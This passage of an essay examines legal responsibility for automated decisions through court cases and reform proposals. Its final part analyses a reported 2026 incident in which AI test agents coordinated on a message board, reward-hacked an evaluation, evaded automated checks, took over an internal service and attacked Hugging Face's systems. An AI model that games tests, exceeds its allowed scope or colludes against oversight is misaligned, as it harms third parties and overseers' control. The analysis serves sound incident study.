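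Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought it artificial to judge the trades by what Boonen had in mind long before them. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Boonen emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance concluded that a court should set the contracts aside, since the error was obvious and Quoine could reverse it without harming anyone else. He did not think Quoine's carelessness should prevent this, because the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable. The majority thought the email came too late to show what Boonen knew before the trades, and that his surprise suggested he had not planned to exploit such a breakdown.

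The majority objected that Mance's test disregards the parties' agreement to trade in a way that made contracts binding before anybody looked at them. The objection is serious because traders need to know whether a completed trade will stand. Mance's test is easy to apply at 250 times the market price, but it would be much harder to apply at 1.3 times. However, the majority's rule provides certainty by leaving out the most obvious fact about these trades, that nobody would have knowingly agreed to them.

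The rule also depends heavily on the kind of program. The judges defined a deterministic program as one that always produces the same output from the same input, and added that it can't develop its own responses. But a program can have the first property without the second. A neural network that scores loan applications may always give the same applicant the same score, but its programmers may have no idea what that score will be, because training determined the numbers inside it. Boonen's knowledge is relevant because he chose the price of 10 bitcoin himself. The trial judge saw that the law would need to develop for artificial intelligence that "could be said to have a mind of its own".

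### An airline's chatbot

After a grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot's answer, people who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid $794.98 to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and $845.38 to return, then applied well within the 90 days. Air Canada refused the application.

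In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal had to decide whether the airline had committed negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

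Rivers considered only Moffatt's state of mind, not what the chatbot's programmers had known or whether anyone at Air Canada had meant what the chatbot said. Rivers accepted that Moffatt had believed the chatbot and would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. He also thought it was reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot, because customers should not have to check one part of a website against another.

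Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, so this was not strict liability, which would make a company pay however careful it had been. But the airline had given him no evidence about how it built or tested the chatbot. A company with good testing records might have won under the same rule, even if its customer had lost just as much money.

The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The damages should apparently have been $670.88, since the decision contains two $10 addition errors against Moffatt, one in the total for the original tickets and the other in the total for a reduced fare. This is a small example of Kerr's point. Rivers presumably didn't intend to award $20 too little, but nobody would conclude that he had made no decision.

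The case is weak legal authority because the tribunal handles small claims, Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada did not supply the contract terms it relied on. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, described the decision as an incremental step from earlier law, which had focused on people's liability for pre-programmed tools.

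### When nobody foresaw the output

The table compares the three results.

| Case | Output | State of mind that mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pintarich | A letter that appeared to cancel about $318,000 of interest | The officer's | No decision, so the tax office was not bound |
| Quoine | Sales of ether at about 250 times the market rate | The programmer's | The contracts were valid |
| Moffatt | A false statement about refunds | The customer's | The airline paid damages |

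These rules do not directly conflict, because the cases raised different legal questions. Pintarich needed the letter to be an exercise of a public power, whereas Moffatt needed only compensation for a careless statement. But the first two cases treat the absence of a human decision in opposite ways. The tax office was not bound by its letter because nobody had concluded that Pintarich's interest should be cancelled. B2C2's contracts were binding even though nobody at B2C2 or among its customers had agreed to the particular trades in ether.

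Suppose a firm trains a trading program to maximize profit. The program learns to detect when other firms' systems are failing and to offer them terrible prices at those moments. Its programmers did not intend or expect this. If contracts required a mental process, as the tax decision did, none of the program's trades would be contracts, including the thousands of ordinary ones. The Singapore Court of Appeal avoided this result by accepting that people can agree in advance to be bound by what their programs do.

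But its way of attributing knowledge fails in this example too. The programmers did not know that only mistaken traders would accept these offers, and did not plan to exploit them. The firm could keep its profits, at least until someone noticed what the program was doing. A court might find that the programmers ought to have known, but that gets harder to show as systems become less predictable. The court would also have to find that the firm had behaved unconscionably. The rule also gives the firm a reason not to study its program closely.

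The approach in Moffatt works best for an output that nobody expected, because it doesn't require anyone to have had a particular thought about it. Air Canada could be liable without foreseeing the false statement about refunds, because a company should take care that the information it gives customers is accurate. The two dissents have the same advantage. Kerr asked how the world would understand a letter, and Mance asked what a reasonable trader would think of a price. Both questions can be answered even if the output surprised everyone who worked on the system.

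Even so, a standard of reasonable care has limits. If a careful company had no reason to expect a new kind of harm, such as an autonomous agent breaking into another firm's computers, only strict liability would make it pay. Compensation for carelessness also can't replace every other remedy. If Pintarich had sued over a careless letter, he might have recovered what he lost by relying on it, such as the cost of borrowing in a hurry, but not necessarily the interest the letter appeared to cancel.

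### Reform in Australia, England and California

In 2023, an Australian royal commission reported on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had used automated income averaging to demand money unlawfully from people on benefits. The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services, and in late 2024 the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to Australia's Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs.

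Disclosure alone would not have helped Pintarich. A law like the one on business names, which treats a program's decision as the agency's, might not have helped him either. The tax office had never authorised its template system to decide anything about interest, so it could have argued that the program had made no decision either. A reform that covered his case would have to protect people who reasonably rely on an official letter, however the agency produced it.

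In July 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales published *AI and the Law*, a discussion paper that makes no proposals for reform. The Commission warns of liability gaps, in which an AI system causes harm but no person is legally responsible, and discusses how hard it is to apply requirements such as knowledge and intention to autonomous systems. It also raises the radical option of giving some AI systems legal personality, so that they could be sued. This would help people like Moffatt only if the system had money or insurance, and it could hurt them by giving airlines the separate legal entity that Rivers refused to recognise.

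Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm.

### Judging AI without intentions

The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a more general solution in their 2024 essay *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many legal rules depend on intention, which they think current AI programs do not have in the way people do. If courts apply those rules unchanged, companies may escape liability by using software for work that people used to do.

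Ayres and Balkin therefore want the law to hold AI programs to objective standards, and to make the people and companies that design, deploy and use those programs responsible for meeting the standards. Under existing standards, the law can presume that someone intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of an action, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability.

Defamation is one of Ayres and Balkin's main examples. In the United States, a public figure who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This rule exists so that people are not too afraid of lawsuits to discuss public affairs. A program has no such fear, so they would treat a defamatory output more like an injury from a badly designed product and ask whether the company took reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

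ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for the company, partly because he had not shown that it was even negligent. The court rejected his argument that releasing a system known to make mistakes was negligent in itself. So replacing the test of intention with one of reasonable care would not have been enough for Walters to win on the evidence he had.

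An interpretationist might reject the premise that AI programs lack intentions, since attributing beliefs and goals to some models already predicts much of what they do. But this objection matters less than it seems, because courts often apply objective standards even to people, who certainly have intentions. For example, a careless driver is liable for an accident regardless of what she was thinking about.

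A stronger objection is that some conduct is wrong only because of the intention behind it. Boonen set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin to keep his program running. Another programmer might have set the same price as a trap for traders whose systems had failed. The offers and the losses would look identical, so an objective standard would have to either allow the trap or forbid a sensible precaution. Presuming that people intend what they can foresee doesn't solve this, because Boonen could also foresee that trades at his price were possible.

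If a person chose the price, a court can still ask why, as the judges in Singapore did. The hardest case is the trained program that learned to set traps by itself. One solution is to regulate the outcome, for example by having exchanges cancel any trade too far from the market price. That works if regulators can describe the harmful conduct in advance. Describing deception in advance is harder because it can consist entirely of true statements.

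Another solution is to test what the program's behaviour depends on. Experts could run it in simulated markets that differ only in whether other traders' systems are failing. If the program offered extreme prices only during those failures, and stopped when they were no longer profitable for it, a court could treat it as exploiting the other traders' mistakes without deciding whether it has intentions. This would have cleared Boonen's program of setting a trap only if the test could also distinguish a failure on the exchange from an innocent shortage of offers, because his fallback price applied in both cases.

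## The inquiry into why AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The agents were language models that worked on long tasks by running commands on a computer. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how good its models were at hacking.

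OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

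### A false belief about the scorer

The test was ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, which the developers did not intend. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

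Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had obtained a flag improperly. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags.

Someone who knew only the facts about the scorer would have expected the agents to submit their flags and stop. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days working on ways to make a cheat look legitimate. Some hoped that records of other test runs, stored on Hugging Face, would contain clues about the scorer. This behaviour makes sense only if we take their false belief into account, just as John looks for his cat in the basket because he wrongly believes it is there.

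### The evidence for the motive

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour of recruitment and label the motives in each agent's written reasoning. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
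| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two motives, so these counts give little reason to favour one over the other. When GPT-5.6 Sol was made to pick a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues say these two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want the record of another attempt for what it revealed about scoring.

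A better argument is that the agents would have had little use for an answer key. They could already produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no proper solution. They thought they lacked a way past the scorer, and most messages on the board before the attack were about that problem. One leading coordinator also hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test's target programs, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time instead.

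Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have time to inspect the labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them, and they could not question the research model. Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced a decision, as the hint experiments showed.

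We also can't treat the 97 agents' explanations as independent evidence, because the 100 agents in the sample joined at about the same time after reading the same message board. If a few influential messages presented the attack as a way to learn about the scorer, many agents may have repeated that explanation.

### Rival explanations

Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's technical report is closer to this explanation. It describes the agents as pursuing the goal of solving their evaluation tasks and inferring that Hugging Face might host "models, datasets, and solutions" relevant to those tasks.

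The two reports are compatible if "solving" a task just means getting a passing score. But an agent that tries to fool the scorer is no longer trying to solve the task in the ordinary sense. Where the reports do agree, their agreement adds little evidence, because OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside investigation.

The agents may also have been acting for one another. Only 21 of the 100 gave this as a motive for joining, but in other projects many agents risked ruining their own chances of passing by running experiments to get information for the others. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. So an agent may have joined because others asked it to, and the scorer may have been the group's goal more than its own.

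Less evidence supports malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found that agents often tried to evade automated checks, but found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive people.

The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and then carried on. Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Graff objected that nothing in a scoring system takes a consideration to count in favour of a decision. These agents at least wrote down considerations for and against what they were about to do, which the loan formula could not do. An experiment could help to show whether those considerations affected what the agents did.

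### A formal test of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a definition that researchers can apply to software. An agent intended to cause an outcome o by doing a if some other action a′ would have been at least as good for it had o been guaranteed anyway. In terms of expected utility, EU, this means

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′ with o guaranteed)

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew the fire would destroy it.

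People often act for several reasons, so guaranteeing only one of the outcomes they want may not change what they do. Ward and colleagues therefore let o be a set of outcomes, as long as guaranteeing only part of the set would not make the other action as good. This condition keeps side effects out of the set.

Suppose that an agent loses 4 points in time and risk by attacking Hugging Face, and that it expects to obtain details of the scorer and solutions to its task. Each is worth some number of points to the agent, and the two numbers add up. If we give it one of them beforehand, it will attack only if the other is worth more than 4 points. The table shows four imaginary agents, all of which attack if we give them nothing.

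| | Worth of scorer details | Worth of solutions | Given scorer details | Given solutions | Given both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 | 3 | stops | attacks | stops |
| Agent B | 3 | 6 | attacks | stops | stops |
| Agent C | 6 | 6 | attacks | attacks | stops |
| Agent D | 3 | 3 | stops | stops | stops |

Agent A intends to learn about the scorer, and getting the solutions is a welcome extra. For Agent B, it is the other way around. Agents C and D intend both, but C would consider either aim enough to justify the attack, while D needs both. C is like the clerk whose supervisor was about to order the refusal anyway, because removing one cause would not change the outcome.

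All four agents might write that they wanted both things, as most of the real agents did. If the strongest version of Wijk and colleagues' claim is right, most of the real agents were like A.

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test, for when nobody knows what an agent values. Researchers guarantee the outcome the agent may be pursuing and observe whether its behaviour changes. In one example, a program trained to play a video game ran to the end of each level, where there was always a coin. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not enough to explain why it ran.

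### Reruns that could settle it

One experiment would be to repeat the evaluation and tell the agents the truth about the scorer, which is that nobody would check how they had obtained their flags. An agent that wanted solutions only in order to pass would no longer need them, so A and B would both hand in their flags and stop. This rerun could show that the agents attacked in order to pass, but not whether they were after the scorer or the answers.

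A better experiment would use a scorer that actually checks the agents' records. In one set of runs, researchers would give every agent full details of this scorer. In another, they would keep the scorer secret but supply solutions and records of other attempts, with anything about scoring removed. If a task had no solution, they would have to tell the agent so.

If most attacks stopped in the first set of runs and continued in the second, that would support Wijk and colleagues' explanation. The opposite result would support the explanation that the agents wanted answers. If the attacks continued in both, the researchers should supply both things together, in case the agents were like C. Any attacks that still continued would need another explanation, such as curiosity or loyalty to the group. To test for loyalty, the researchers could give the scorer details to half of the agents and stop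 them from sharing the details. If those agents attacked more often when the others lacked the details than when the others had them too, they were probably attacking partly on the others' behalf.

Giving an agent information may also change more than researchers intend. Ward and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, their test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More plausibly, the added sentence made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, a note about the scorer might make agents behave because it reminds them that someone is checking. Some runs should therefore include an equally official note with no useful information about scoring.

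The agents also influenced one another, so 700 agents on one message board would count as a single trial, and researchers would have to compare many such groups. They would need an imitation of Hugging Face on a sealed network. Above all, they would need the research model, which OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol instead, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents and may have had different motives.

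### What the explanation changed in the remedy

OpenAI's plan covers security and containment, monitoring, alignment (training models to pursue the goals their developers want), and incident response. Whether the agents were after the scorer or the answers makes little difference to this plan, since a model that breaks into another company for either purpose needs better containment and better training.

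The broader explanation, that the agents were trying to pass a test by any available means, matters more. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI discusses it as a common problem in training and evaluation. If the agents had only been following another hacker's instructions, keeping the hacker out might have been enough. Because they attacked in order to pass the test, OpenAI also has reason to change how it trains them.

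The agents' motive also suggests ways to fix the test. Telling them the truth about the scorer would have removed their reason to attack, but they could then have submitted their flags, and OpenAI would have learned little about their skill. Building the check they believed in would have made the test fairer but left them with the same reason to attack. A better fix would be to remove the impossible tasks, or to give credit to an agent that correctly reports its task is impossible.

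The motive doesn't explain why the agents were willing to attack Hugging Face for a pass. According to OpenAI, the research agents had trained while an unintended message board and internet access were available. As early as 12 May, an agent in training left a note asking others for a file it could not get. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists further questions METR wants such inquiries to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave these questions out of the August inquiry.

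### Who gave an account to whom

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public the next day. It later let Wijk and colleagues work at its offices for six days, interview researchers and study the records of about 1,300 agents. But OpenAI set the dates they could cover, could redact anything that was not public, and limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning.

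The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blames OpenAI for the investigation's terms and calls for access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. That seems reasonable, because Hugging Face and the public should not have to depend on what the company responsible chooses to release.

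The agents explained themselves only to one another. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents on the message board for consent. Another refused, saying it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. This is a small example of asking for reasons and acting on them. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none did. The research model has been deactivated, so nobody can ask it for its reasons now. If OpenAI restored it, a new instance would know about the attack only from the records it was given.

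### Responsibility without a guilty agent

Nobody told the agents to attack, so the case may look like an example of Matthias's responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine does. Matthias was writing about machines that learn, which their makers and operators may be unable to predict or control.

People at OpenAI were in a position to know that agents were getting around their restrictions, though perhaps nobody there could have predicted that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face on 11 July. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation but advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline, added protections and resumed the evaluations two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*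 (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Keshet argued in 2026 that sampling, the random draw that determines each next word, is not choosing and so cannot be a basis for responsibility. When someone rolls a die to decide which word to write, we don't hold the die responsible for the result.

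Random draws can't fully explain the attack, however. More than 90% of the agents on the message board when it began soon joined, so the outcome did not depend on a few unlucky draws. The probabilities strongly favoured joining, and they depended on what each agent had read. A defender of Keshet could reply that responding to what one has read is still not choosing, since training fixed how the model would respond. But that argument is about what choice requires rather than about sampling, and it would apply equally to a model that always picked the most likely word.

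Even if Keshet is right, the agents' motive can still be worth knowing. Ward and colleagues test only whether behaviour would change if an outcome were guaranteed, which does not require that anyone deserve blame. Suppose a chimpanzee escapes from a zoo to get at fruit in the garden next door. The zoo should find out why it escaped, because moving the fruit may prevent another escape. Knowing the motive does not make the chimpanzee responsible for the broken fence or excuse the zoo for leaving the cage unlocked.

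Naming the agents' motive can likewise help OpenAI fix the fault without shifting the blame to the agents. The blame doesn't depend on which motive they had, since a court can ask whether a company took reasonable care without deciding what its software wanted. But a motive can distract from the people involved if it is the only explanation the public hears. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluations. That may well be true, but people at OpenAI also gave the agents a test with impossible tasks, switched off safeguards, and restarted the evaluations two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service.
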